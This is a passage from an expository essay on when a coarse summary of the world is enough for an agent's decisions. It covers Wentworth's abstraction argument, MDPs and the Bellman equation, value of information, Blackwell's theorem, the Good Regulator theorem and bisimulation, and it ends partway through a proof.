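# When a summary of the world is enough for an agent's decisions

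## What it means to care only about a summary

In decision theory, a summary is a function that takes a full description of some part of the world and returns a coarser one. For example, a street map of New York shows the streets but leaves out potholes, lane markings and road widths. The full description is called the low-level state and written X (or s, if it changes over time), and its summary is f(X). Low-level states with the same summary form a block, so two versions of New York that differ only in their potholes belong to the same block. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from rewards, usually call such a function a state abstraction.

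An agent may work from a summary because it cannot handle more detail, or because it does not care about the rest. The second case is more puzzling, because an agent that doesn't care about a detail may still have to look at it or change it to get what it wants.

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made the strong claim that an agent whose goals do not explicitly involve anything near X cares only about controlling f(X). In one of his examples, anything more than a few microns from a transistor on a computer chip is affected only by whether the transistor is on or off, not by its exact voltage. In his other example, the pull of one distant star on another depends on total mass, momentum and position, not on the churning of plasma inside. So an agent that wants a certain result from a computation cares about the voltages only because they determine which transistors are on.

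The f in this claim is a particular function. It holds whatever information about X reaches far-away things, once noise in between has wiped out the rest. Write Y for the far-away things and u(Y) for how much the agent likes them. Because Y depends on X only through f(X), the probability of any outcome y given X equals its probability given f(X), and the expected utility is

E[u(Y) | X] = Σ P(y | f(X)) · u(y), summed over all outcomes y.

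X appears on the right-hand side only inside f(X), so two values of X in the same block give the agent the same expected utility, whatever u is.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had proved theorems about when agents seek power, thought the claim was too strong as worded and proposed adding "if it cares at all". His counterexample was an agent with a constant utility function. Such an agent likes every outcome equally, so it cares about neither X nor f(X). He expected less trivial cases too, and they are easy to construct. For example, if a lamp depends on a single output of the chip, an agent that only wants the lamp lit can ignore most of the on/off states as well as the voltages. The amendment only slightly weakens Wentworth's claim, but it means that f(X) is an upper limit on what can matter to a distant goal, and a given goal may need much less.

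A reader of Wentworth's argument raised a different worry, that the low-level details may matter as a means to an end. Wentworth answered that the end is f(X) itself, and that the agent will be indifferent between any values of X with the same f(X). Each is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a transistor counts as off below 0.5 volts, and the agent can add one pulse of 0.3 volts. The transistor is off at both 0.4 and 0.1 volts, and everything far away behaves the same in either case. But if the agent wants it on, the pulse works from 0.4 volts and fails from 0.1. The agent is therefore indifferent between final voltages with the same f(X), but not between starting voltages, because an agent that pushes on X is itself near X, with no noise between them.

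In his reply, Turner also distinguished X, something to care about, from f(X), something to condition on, meaning to treat as known when working out the probabilities of everything else. In this usage, an agent values X for its own sake and f(X) for what it implies about other things the agent cares about. He suggested that caring about something, Y, makes an agent care about certain summary information, and that caring about this information makes it try to control certain features of the world.

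Suppose an agent's reward depends only on the summary f(X). Then f describes what the agent values, but it may leave out information the agent needs to make decisions. Wentworth's f includes that information by construction, since he defined it as the information that reaches Y. An f taken from a goal has no such guarantee. For example, an agent may care only about whether the transistor is on, but that summary leaves out the number that determines whether the pulse will work.

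Another of Wentworth's essays, *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, helps clarify the second job. In his account, every summary answers some class of queries correctly, and it is valid or invalid only relative to such a class. For example, treating stars as points with a mass and a momentum correctly predicts how they move while they stay far apart, but fails when they come close enough for tidal forces to tear them up.

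A summary can lose predictive information without affecting anything the agent values. The essay's main example is a program that runs as two identical copies, where the outcome depends only on what the two copies output. Describing one copy as "something that maximises this objective" loses predictive information, because the discarded details of its calculation correlate with those of the other copy. Wentworth admitted that he did not see why this loss should matter, which he called "kind of embarrassing". An agent only needs to know whether the lost information affects something it values.

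### States, policies and value

Stating any of this exactly takes a model with time in it. The standard one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. David Abel's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), defines an MDP by six ingredients:

- a set of states, the possible configurations of the world
- a set of actions
- a reward function, which attaches a number to what happens at each step
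- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1
- a probability for each possible starting state

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In chess, the state must therefore include more than the positions of the pieces. A player may castle only if the king and the rook have not yet moved, for example, and two identical boards can differ in that respect. The state has to record whether those pieces have moved, whose turn it is, and anything else about earlier play that affects the rules, such as whether a pawn has just advanced two squares, which may expose it to a special capture on the next move only, and how often each position has occurred, since repetition can end the game in a draw. Once the state includes all of this, a player can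 forget the rest of the game's history.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later, and about 0.35 ten steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The return is the discounted total of rewards from some moment onward.

A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of choosing each action. The remaining definitions are standard, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets them out compactly, with β where most computer scientists write γ. The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s, whatever π would have recommended, and follows π after that. A star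 marks the best achievable versions, V∗ and Q∗. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

V∗(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V∗(s′) | s, a] }

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the current step and s′ is the next state. The value of a state is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, if the agent chooses well.

Abel assumes what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that one can think of any goal as maximising an expected sum of such rewards. The hypothesis has critics, but the result below does not depend on it in its general form.

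### When two plans are equally good

Suppose the reward depends on the state only through the summary, so that r = g(f(s)) for some bounded function g. Let a plan be a starting state together with a policy. Then two plans that give every sequence of summaries the same probability have the same expected return.

The proof is short. A plan produces a random sequence of low-level states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Applying f to each gives a sequence of summaries z₀, z₁, z₂, and the return is

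g(z₀) + γ·g(z₁) + γ²·g(z₂) + …

No low-level state appears in this sum. A plan's expected return is the average of the sum across all summary sequences, weighted by each sequence's probability under the plan. If every sequence is as probable under one plan as under another, the two plans have the same expected return.

The plans may otherwise pass through entirely different low-level states, and their policies may consult low-level detail at every step, since the result concerns only the values of f they produce. But the reward must not depend on the action taken. If pressing a certain button costs money, two plans with identical summaries can have different returns, and the summary has to be expanded to include the spending.

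Matching the probabilities of whole sequences of summaries is more than expected return requires. Because discounted rewards add up, two plans have the same expected return if they give each summary the same probability at each time step. Suppose there are two steps, the summary is 0 or 1, and the reward equals the summary. One plan tosses a coin once and keeps the result for both steps, while another tosses a fresh coin at each step. Both have a one-half chance of a 1 at each step, so both have an expected return of 0.5 + 0.5γ, even though they produce sequences with different probabilities. A risk-averse agent would still distinguish between them, because the single toss gives a return of either 0 or 1 + γ, with equal probability. Matching whole sequences works for that agent too, because it fixes the full distribution of returns as well as the average.

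It also covers goals that do not come as step-by-step rewards. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal more generally, as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experience, where an experience is a whole sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form one class, which they call a telic state, from the Greek for an end or purpose. In their example, a walker can take six routes to the park. If the walker cares only about reaching the park, all six belong to one class. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the same six routes split into two classes, those that pass the café and those that do not.

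The idea has been traced to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under one concept because the things serve the same purpose. On this view, cups are cups because people can drink from them, and they need not have anything else in common.

In the coffee example, the goal "at the park, having had coffee" depends on the past, unlike "at the park" alone. To fit that goal into an MDP with reward g(f(s)), the state needs an entry for whether the walker has had coffee, and f has to keep that entry. Amir and colleagues give a harder case, in which a food pellet appears only after an animal has visited a list of places in order, with a time limit on each leg. A Markov state would need an entry for every place and a clock for the intervals, and they point out that the number of states generally grows exponentially. So a summary that looks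 simple when described as a goal may not be a small function of the present state.

Requiring two distributions to satisfy a goal with exactly the same probability is unrealistic in a noisy world, so they also let an agent treat distributions as equivalent when the probabilities are within some ε of each other. This makes the grouping more usable, but the relation is no longer transitive, since A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are more than ε apart.

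### Same summary now, different futures

The indifference result compares plans, and therefore whole futures. It does not imply that two low-level states with the same summary are interchangeable.

A chess-playing agent commonly receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw at the end of the game, and nothing before then. A summary with four values (won, lost, drawn, unfinished) is enough to determine every reward, so it fully describes what the agent values. But the agent can't choose a move from this summary alone, because every position in which there is still a move to choose is summarized as "unfinished".

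The Bellman equation locates the trouble. With reward g(f(s)), it becomes

V∗(s) = g(f(s)) + γ · max over a of E[V∗(s′) | s, a]

The first term is the same for every state in a block. The second term depends on where each action leads from s, which the assumption about rewards doesn't restrict. So two states in the same block can have the same rewards but different values.

An agent is terminally indifferent between two states when it assigns them the same reward, regardless of what they lead to. A detail is instrumentally relevant when it changes what the agent can later obtain, though the detail itself carries no reward. An agent can be terminally indifferent to a detail that is instrumentally relevant. For example, a chess player may place no value on a rook's position in itself, but the position affects the player's chance of winning. If an agent would give up some reward to move from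 one state to another with the same summary, it is indifferent between them only in the terminal sense.

"Cares only about f(X)" can mean that the agent's rewards depend on X only through f(X), which someone designing the agent can make true. It can also be a prediction that differences in X will affect the agent's behaviour only if they change f(X). This prediction can be false even when the rewards depend on X only through f(X).

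Abel's thesis gives the example of a hiker heading for a tent across a river. A model with six states, representing regions of the wood, the bridge and the camp, is enough to plan the route. The model rightly leaves out moving clouds, the breeze and a passing bird, but it also leaves out the weather as a whole, the hiker's precise orientation and the finer details of the hiker's physical condition. Abel notes that the six states would be entirely insufficient for some problems. One such problem would be a storm that floods the bridge. Reaching the tent would then depend on the weather, even though the hiker cares only about being in the tent.

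Amir and colleagues face the same difficulty when they let an agent act on its telic states. In their main setting, a policy may use the entire past, but in an appendix they restrict it to an estimate of which telic state the past experience came from. They acknowledge that this discards information irrelevant to the goal, that the result "is not necessarily Markovian", and that acting on it may not be optimal in the Bayesian sense. They want to model how people and animals divide up experience, and some loss of performance may be acceptable for that purpose, since people do overlook things. It is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that an agent can act on the summary without losing performance, because grouping experiences by how much the agent wants them does not by itself produce groups from which the agent can predict or plan.

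### A robot on its way home

A small example has all of these features. A robot is either Away or at Home, its battery is either charged or empty, and the robot is one of five colours, so there are 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 low-level states. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at Home and 0 for every step Away, and it never leaves Home once it arrives. The discount factor is 0.9.

It has two actions. "Go" reaches Home with probability 0.9 if the battery is charged and 0 if the battery is empty. "Charge" fills the battery and takes one step. Nothing else changes the battery, and nothing changes the colour.

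| Robot is | Action | Next step | Reward this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, charged | Go | Home with probability 0.9; otherwise still Away, charged | 0 |
| Away, charged | Charge | Away, charged | 0 |
| Away, empty | Go | Away, empty | 0 |
| Away, empty | Charge | Away, charged | 0 |
| Home | either | Home | 1 |

Location is the summary that describes what this robot values. It divides the states into two blocks of ten, Home and Away, and g is 1 for Home and 0 for Away. The robot is terminally indifferent between the ten Away states because each earns 0, whether charged or empty, red or blue.

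Suppose the robot is rewarded only for location and starts Away with an empty battery. Pressing Go for ever and pressing Charge for ever both produce the sequence Away, Away, Away, … with certainty, and both have a return of 0. The indifference result therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer either plan, even though Charge leaves it with a full battery it never uses.

The robot's location alone does not determine the probability that Go will bring it Home from Away. That probability is 0.9 in five of the ten states in the block and 0 in the other five.

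## Testing a summary for a single decision

The robot's location fails the most direct test of whether a summary is enough. Suppose an agent makes one decision. It learns something about the low-level state X, takes an action a, and receives an outcome w that it values, such as a sum of money. The summary f(X) is enough for this decision if, for every action and every outcome,

P(w | X, a) = P(w | f(X), a).

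A summary passes the outcome test if, once the agent knows which block the state is in, the remaining detail does not change the probability of anything the agent values, whichever action it takes.

A summary that passes the test is enough for the decision. The argument is the same as for Wentworth's distant goals, applied to each action in turn. Each action has the same expected utility in any two states in the same block, so an action that is best in one state is also best in the other. This holds for every goal that concerns the same outcomes, as long as w includes any loss from acting itself.

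The robot's location fails because the chance that Go leads Home also depends on the battery. Yet suppose the robot may press only one button, once, and earns its reward only if it is Home afterwards. With a charged battery, Go is better than Charge. With an empty battery both are useless, so the robot loses nothing by pressing Go. A robot that knows only its location can press Go in all ten Away states and do as well as one that also checks its battery. (With more presses it would need to check, since charging first could pay off later.)

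So a weaker condition can also be enough, namely that each block has some action that is best in every state of the block. Call this the best-action test. Write U(a, x) for the expected utility of action a in state x. An agent that knows X can expect

E[ max over a of U(a, X) ],

while an agent that knows only f(X) must choose one action for the whole block, and can expect

E[ max over a of E[U(a, X) | f(X)] ].

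For an agent that learns only f(X) to have the same expected utility as one that learns X, the action it chooses for each block must be a best action in every state in that block that might occur. Otherwise it does worse in at least one state and better in none. The best-action test is therefore exact for an agent that learns only f(X), but its result depends on the agent's utility function as well as on the probabilities.

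### Two coins and two bets

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. The low-level state is how each coin lands, and the summary is the number of heads. An agent that values only money can take bet A, which pays 1 if at least one coin lands heads and loses 2 otherwise, or decline and get 0.

With no information, bet A is worth ¾ · 1 − ¼ · 2 = 0.25, so the agent takes it. If the agent learns the number of heads first, it declines when there are none and wins 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.75. Seeing both coins also gives 0.75, because the bet's payoff doesn't depend on which coin landed heads.

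The agent is now also offered bet B, which pays 1.5 if the first coin is heads and loses 1.5 otherwise. The agent may take at most one bet.

| First coin, second coin | Number of heads | Bet A | Bet B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | A |
| Tails, tails | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | Decline |

An agent that knows only the number of heads takes B when there are two. When there is one, B is as likely to lose as to win, so the agent takes A. Its average winnings are ¼ · 1.5 + ½ · 1 = 0.875. An agent that sees both coins also takes B when only the first coin is heads, which raises the average to ¼ · (1.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 0) = 1.

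The agent still values only money, but it would now pay up to 0.125 to find out which coin landed heads.

The agent can earn the full 1 without the full detail by using a different summary with three values: first coin heads, only the second coin heads, and no heads. This summary groups the top two rows of the table, since each bet pays the same in both. If bet A were the only bet, two values would be enough: at least one head and no heads.

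### What a detail is worth

The value of information is the expected utility of the agent's best choice with it, minus that of the best choice without it. Free information can't have negative value, since the agent can always ignore it. When A is the only bet, the number of heads is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and seeing the coins adds nothing. When both bets are available, the number of heads is worth 0.625 and seeing the coins adds another 0.125.

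This differs from the amount of information in Claude Shannon's sense, which depends only on probabilities. Shannon's measure, entropy, is 1.5 bits both for the number of heads and for the three-valued summary that earns more money. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, quotes the engineer Ronald Howard as saying that if losing all your assets in the stock market is as probable as having whale steak for dinner, then learning of either event carries the same amount of information.

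The economist Jacob Marschak wanted to compare sources of information by how much they help the person using them. In *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (1963), he describes the typical problem as jointly choosing an information channel and a rule for acting on its messages, with the cost of the messages counted in the utility. When messages have a cost, the coarser source can be better. If seeing each coin costs 0.2 more than learning the number of heads, the agent with both bets available should learn only the number.

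His 1969 paper gives a recipe for describing the states themselves. The recipe starts with a table of benefits that has a row for each action and a column for each state. It merges states with identical columns and actions with identical rows, and deletes any action that is never better than some other. In the coin example, "heads, heads" and "heads, tails" have identical columns, so the recipe merges them.

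Whether two states count as the same depends on the question. Marschak points out that a gallon of whisky costs as much to transport a hundred miles as a gallon of gasoline, so someone calculating transport costs can treat them as the same. They may still benefit the recipient differently.

Marschak's recipe usually keeps more detail than the best-action test requires. In the robot's single decision, Go is worth 0.9 with a charged battery and 0 with an empty one, so the recipe separates those states even though the robot should press Go in both. But the recipe can also merge states that the outcome test separates. For example, if an action yields 0 for certain in one state and a fair gamble between 1 and −1 in another, an agent that cares only about average winnings values it equally in both.

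### Savage's small worlds

Any such table leaves out nearly everything. The value of winning 1.5, for example, depends on prices, the agent's health and what happens next week. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called the simplified description a small world and the fully detailed one the grand world. An outcome in the small world is therefore a gamble in the grand world. The problem is to determine when a decision made in the small world agrees with the one the agent would make in the grand world.

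For an agent that maximises expected utility there is a simple answer. Give each coarse outcome c the average utility of the detailed outcomes ω that it covers:

u(c) = Σ P(ω | c) · u(ω).

Averaging these averages gives the same result as averaging over the details directly. But a table with a single number for c works only if the average for c is the same whichever action leads to it. For example, a traveller can drive or take the train to reach a meeting by noon, but driving means looking for a parking space. A single number for "there by noon" will be wrong for at least one of the two actions. The traveller has to split the outcome or let its utility depend on the action.

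The probabilities can also be wrong. Savage inferred a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer, and he recognised that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give probabilities that disagree with the grand world's. For example, if the prize is an umbrella, a person may prefer betting on rain to betting on dry weather because umbrellas are more useful in the rain. An observer who assumes the prize is equally good in all weather will conclude that the person thinks rain is more likely.

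Whether a summary can safely replace outcomes with their average also depends on the agent's decision rule. A cautious agent might score a gamble halfway between its average and its worst outcome. It would score an even chance of 0 or 4 at 1, since the average is 2 and the worst outcome is 0. But if the small world lists this gamble as a single outcome worth 2, the agent would score it at 2. The agent's choices can therefore depend on how finely its options are described.

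Later critics doubted that anyone could carry out the comparison. Savage illustrated the difference in scale with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before leaping. In a large world, some bridges cannot be crossed in advance, and Binmore argues that rational decisions there need something beyond Bayesian decision theory. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing.

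Both criticisms apply to the tests above. The coin example is a game of chance with four possible states, so anyone can check the number of heads against all of them. For a decision about a career or a war, nobody has the full list of states, so a summary can only be tested against a more detailed model that someone has written down.

### Sufficient statistics and Blackwell's theorem

Statisticians have a similar test for summaries of data. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, and its probability of heads, p, is unknown. A particular sequence with k heads has probability pᵏ(1 − p)²⁻ᵏ, which depends on the number of heads but not on their order. If there was one head, the two possible orders are equally likely whatever p is.

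A summary of data is a sufficient statistic for an unknown quantity if, given the summary, the probabilities of the full data no longer depend on that quantity. The number of heads is therefore sufficient for p. Someone who knows only that there was one head can make up an order by tossing a fair coin. The made-up record has the same probabilities as the real one, whatever p is, so any rule for deciding from the real record works equally well on average with the made-up one. This covers every decision whose payoff depends only on p and the action, but not bet B, which pays according to the first toss.

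In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell turned this trick of making up the missing data into a general way to compare sources of information. A source is anything that gives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, such as a medical test or a survey. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce its observations by randomly scrambling the other's, without using any more information about the state.

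Blackwell's theorem is that one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the other is a garbling of it. One direction is easy, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. Someone with the better source can garble its observations and then follow whatever rule they would have used with the worse one. The converse, that if one source is never worse than another then the other must be a garbling of it, is much harder to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it only for two possible states. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein then proved it for sources with finitely many possible observations, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

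Many pairs of sources have no ranking in this sense. In the two-coin example, an agent whose only bet is A earns 0.75 using the number of heads and 0.5 using a report of how the first coin landed. If the only bet is B, the agent earns 0.375 using the number of heads and 0.75 using the report. So neither source is a garbling of the other. Even instruments that differ only in precision can lack a ranking. A scale whose error is spread evenly over one gram either way is not better for every decision than one whose error is spread evenly over one and a half grams. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) proves that for some pairs of sources, there is no least informative source among those at least as good as both.

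The theorem also implies that a summary that merges states that can occur is not enough for every decision about X. A summary f(X) is always a garbling of X, so it is never better than X, but X is a garbling of f(X) only if f merges no states that can occur. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) strengthens the result by holding the available actions and the prior probabilities fixed and varying only the utility function. So a change in the agent's goals can make the discarded details matter, even if its options never change.

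One summary of the evidence about X, however, is always enough. Blackwell takes the probability of the observation under each possible state and divides each probability by their total. If the states were equally likely to begin with, the resulting list is the posterior, the probability of each state given the observation. An agent that keeps only this list can do as well in every decision about those states as one that keeps the original observation. The list may be far shorter than the evidence. For example, thousands of coin tosses can be reduced to two probabilities if the only possible states are that the coin is fair or two-headed.

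### When the agent sees the state through noise

So far the agent has learned f(X) exactly. If it instead sees the state only through a noisy signal, the best-action test can give the wrong answer. The following repair job is a concrete version of an abstract example from Rauh and colleagues. A machine is fine with probability 3/8, leaking with probability 3/8 and jammed with probability 1/4. A mechanic can either seal it, which earns 1 if it was leaking, or unjam it, which earns 1 if it was jammed. Either repair earns 0 otherwise.

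The summary "jammed or not" passes the best-action test. If the machine is not jammed, the mechanic should seal it, which does no harm if the machine was already fine. But suppose the mechanic must rely on one of two gauges. Each gauge is equally likely to read 0 or 1. On either gauge, a reading of 0 rules out a jam, and a reading of 1 means a jam with probability one half. Both gauges therefore give the mechanic the same information about the summary.

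The first gauge is more useful. A reading of 0 means the machine is leaking with probability 1/2 on the first gauge, but only 1/4 on the second. If the mechanic seals at 0 and unjams at 1, the expected earnings are 1/2 with the first gauge and 3/8 with the second, and no other rule does better with either gauge.

The summary groups "fine" with "leaking" because sealing is a best action in both, but sealing earns 0 when the machine is fine and 1 when it is leaking. That difference matters when the mechanic is unsure whether the machine is jammed. If a summary passes the outcome test, payoffs depend on the state only through the summary, so the mechanic would earn the same with any two gauges that give the same information about the summary. A designer whose agent will have imperfect sensors should therefore prefer the outcome test.

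Surprisingly, earnings in the example can also rise when the second gauge is made less sensitive. Suppose someone rebuilds it to respond only to whether the machine is jammed. Within each block, jammed or not jammed, it now gives each reading with the average probability that reading had before. The rebuilt gauge behaves like the first one, and earnings rise from 3/8 to 1/2. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because the blurring happens before the measurement, whereas the theorem rules out gains from scrambling the readings afterwards.

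### The Good Regulator theorem

A summary can be enough for a decision without resembling the thing it summarizes. This seems to conflict with a well-known claim from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed to show that anything that controls a system in the best and simplest way must be a model of it. They thought this would tell neuroscientists what a brain has to do to keep its owner alive.

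In their set-up, a system is in some state X, a regulator responds with an action a, and the state and action together determine an outcome w. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The state includes the bird's flight, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as it can be.

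The proof first shows that, in the best regulator, all the actions used in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state the regulator sometimes uses one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could then make the outcomes more predictable by shifting some probability towards whichever outcome was already more common overall, so it was not the best possible regulator. Since the choice between actions that lead to the same outcome makes no difference, a simpler regulator can pick one for each state and always use it. Its action is then a function of the state, a = h(X), and this function is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

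Many readers have found this disappointing because the function h can merge states freely and can even be constant. For example, if the outcome is whatever the regulator does, a regulator that always does the same thing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it counts as a model of a system it ignores. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), suggested that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He also noted that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that copied the state as its output would count as a model too.

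Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that such a loose definition also covers systems with no internal model, so the theorem gives no evidence that agents need one. A simple robot can steer towards a lamp if each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. Its action is a function of the light falling on it, but it contains no map of the room.

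Entropy is also an odd measure of success. One reader, in the comments on Wentworth's essay, imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them will sometimes fail, so its outcome is uncertain. A regulator that does nothing has lower entropy because it gets garbage every time. Another reader replied that a "good" regulator, as the 1970 paper defines it, is only one that is good at keeping things regular. Wentworth thought entropy was a defensible choice, because one can construct a variable whose entropy falls exactly as expected utility rises, but he conceded that the original proof does not work with this construction.

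### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth replaced entropy with expected utility and let the regulator see evidence about the state instead of the state itself. If two pieces of evidence give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same choice and may as well act the same way. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore equivalent to one that computes the posterior and ignores the rest of the evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this version to outcomes that are partly random.

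Equivalence is still a weak condition, since a regulator can act as if it had worked out a posterior without doing so. Wentworth added a memory so that the regulator would have to keep a model. The regulator first sees some evidence, stores part of it, and loses access to the rest. Then it learns which task it faces and must choose an action using only the task and its memory. It stores as little as it can while still acting optimally.

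The result is that its memory must contain the full posterior, provided that the tasks are varied enough. This means that for any two pieces of evidence with different posteriors, at least one possible task has a different best action under each. Suppose the regulator stored the same thing in both cases. If that task came up, it would have to act the same way both times, and it would be wrong at least once. So different posteriors need different memories. Evidence with the same posterior never calls for different actions, so storing any difference there would waste memory. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best way to act.)

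In the two-coin example, the agent has to remember more as the number of possible bets grows. Suppose the agent sees both coins and learns only later which bet it can take or decline. If the bet will certainly be A, the agent only has to remember whether there was a head. If it might be A or B, the agent needs the three-valued summary from before. If it might also be C, which pays 1.5 if the second coin is heads and loses 1.5 otherwise, the agent has to remember how both coins landed.

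If the evidence is uncertain, the tasks must vary even more. Suppose the evidence leaves the agent with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.9 that the first coin is heads. It should take bet B in both cases, so it doesn't need to remember which probability it reached if B is the only bet it might face. But a bet that pays 1 on heads and loses 3 on tails is worth taking only above a probability of 0.75, so an agent that might face this bet has to remember. An agent whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1 has to store the exact value only if the possible tasks include bets with break-even points between every pair of values.

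Few agents will face such a varied range of tasks, and an agent with a narrower range can keep a coarser summary. Wentworth requires only that the memory distinguish the same cases as the posterior. It could encode them in any way, and its parts need not correspond to the parts of the system.

Some readers wanted to apply the result to neural networks, with training data as the evidence, the network's weights as the memory and new inputs as the tasks. One suggested in the comments that real training data might not be varied enough to meet the condition, and that a network would come to store only the information that had mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth called the suggestions basically correct, but added that applying the theorem to any particular network would take careful work to match its parts to those in the proof.

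## Testing a summary for a sequence of decisions

When an agent acts more than once, each action affects the situation in which it makes its next choice. If the agent relies on a summary, the summary therefore has to predict both the reward and the next summary. Otherwise the agent can predict its immediate reward but not the rewards it could get later.

A reward that depends only on f does not guarantee this. Suppose the robot from the earlier example always presses Go, and an observer who sees only its location wants to predict when it will get home. The robot starts Away, and its battery is equally likely to be charged or empty. Its chance of being Home after one step is ½ · 0.9 = 0.45. If it is still Away, the battery is probably empty, because a charged robot usually succeeds. The probability that the battery is charged has fallen to 0.05/0.55 = 1/11, so the chance of reaching Home on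 the next step is only about 0.08. That chance falls below 0.01 after another failure.

The robot was Away each time, but its chance of leaving depended on how long it had been there. So location is not a Markov state, even though it determines every reward. Erreygers and De Bock describe the same problem for random processes in general in *Bounding Inferences for Large-Scale Continuous-Time Markov Chains*. A coarse set of states is often enough to state a question exactly, but the probabilities of moving between those states are unknown or too hard to compute.

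One remedy is to give the coarse model some memory. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) consider an agent that moves around a grid divided into regions. Its chance of getting from one region to another depends on where in the first region it starts. They let the coarse model's probabilities depend on both the current and previous regions, because the previous region indicates where the agent entered the current one. The other remedy is to split the blocks until history no longer matters.

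### Lumpability and bisimulation

Mathematicians worked out how fine the blocks must be first for Markov chains, which have states and transition probabilities but no actions or rewards. In a 1960 textbook, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a chain lumpable for a given grouping if all the states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each of the other blocks. An observer who sees only the blocks of a lumpable chain can predict the next block from the current one, and learning more about the past would not improve the prediction.

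Two states in the same group can have different probabilities of moving to individual states, as long as their total probabilities of moving to each group match. Suppose a frog jumps between four lily pads, two in the sun and two in the shade. From one sunny pad, it jumps to the first shady pad with probability 0.3 and never to the second. From the other sunny pad, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The total probability of jumping into the shade is 0.3 from either sunny pad, so an observer who cares only about sun and shade can treat the two sunny pads as one.

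Bisimulation extends this condition to MDPs. The name comes from computer science, where it describes processes that behave alike, and Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence notions and model minimization in Markov decision processes*, applied it to MDPs. A grouping is a bisimulation if, for any two states s and t in the same block, every action a and every block B,

r(s, a) = r(t, a)

P(B | s, a) = P(B | t, a).

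Here P(B | s, a) is the total probability that action a leads from s to some state in B. In words, for each action, states in the same block earn the same reward and have the same probability of moving to each block. This is the outcome test for a single decision, with the reward and the next block together as the outcome.

If the reward depends only on f, any grouping that keeps f satisfies the first condition. But it can still fail the second, as grouping by the robot's location does.

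When rewards are random, the first condition has two versions. Matching the average reward is enough for an agent that maximises expected return, but a risk-averse agent needs the whole distribution of rewards to match. Castro, Panangaden and Precup's *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* uses the stricter version, because features other than the average, such as the variance, may also matter.

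The definition is circular, since two states belong together only if they lead to states that belong together. A simpler test, grouping states that give the same sequences of rewards, can group states from which an agent's best chances of reward differ. Suppose an agent calls heads or tails, and a correct call earns a reward of 1 on the next step. In one state, the coin lands in full view before the agent calls, and in the other it lands afterwards. Any call decided in advance wins half the time from either state, so each sequence of rewards has the same probability from both. But an agent that looks at the coin before calling can always win from the first state.

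Bisimulation distinguishes these two states because the first leads to a coin showing heads or tails, and the second leads to a coin still in the air. Calling heads has different consequences in each of those three situations. Castro and colleagues prove the general point with an abstract example that has the same structure. They also show how to repair the simpler idea by grouping states by reward, then splitting any block whose states give different probabilities to sequences of blocks. Repeating the split with the new, smaller blocks eventually produces the bisimulation. They hoped that researchers could use this method to estimate a grouping from recorded behaviour, without knowing the transition probabilities.

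### Why all the states in a block have the same value

If a grouping is a bisimulation, an agent can expect the same optimal return from any state in a block. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left.

Let Vₙ(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s when n steps remain. With no steps left, V₀(s) = 0 everywhere, so it is the same throughout each block. With one more step,

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′) }, where the sum is over all next states s′.

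Now assume that Vₙ is the same for all the states in each block, and write vₙ(B) for its value in block B. The sum can then run over blocks instead of states:

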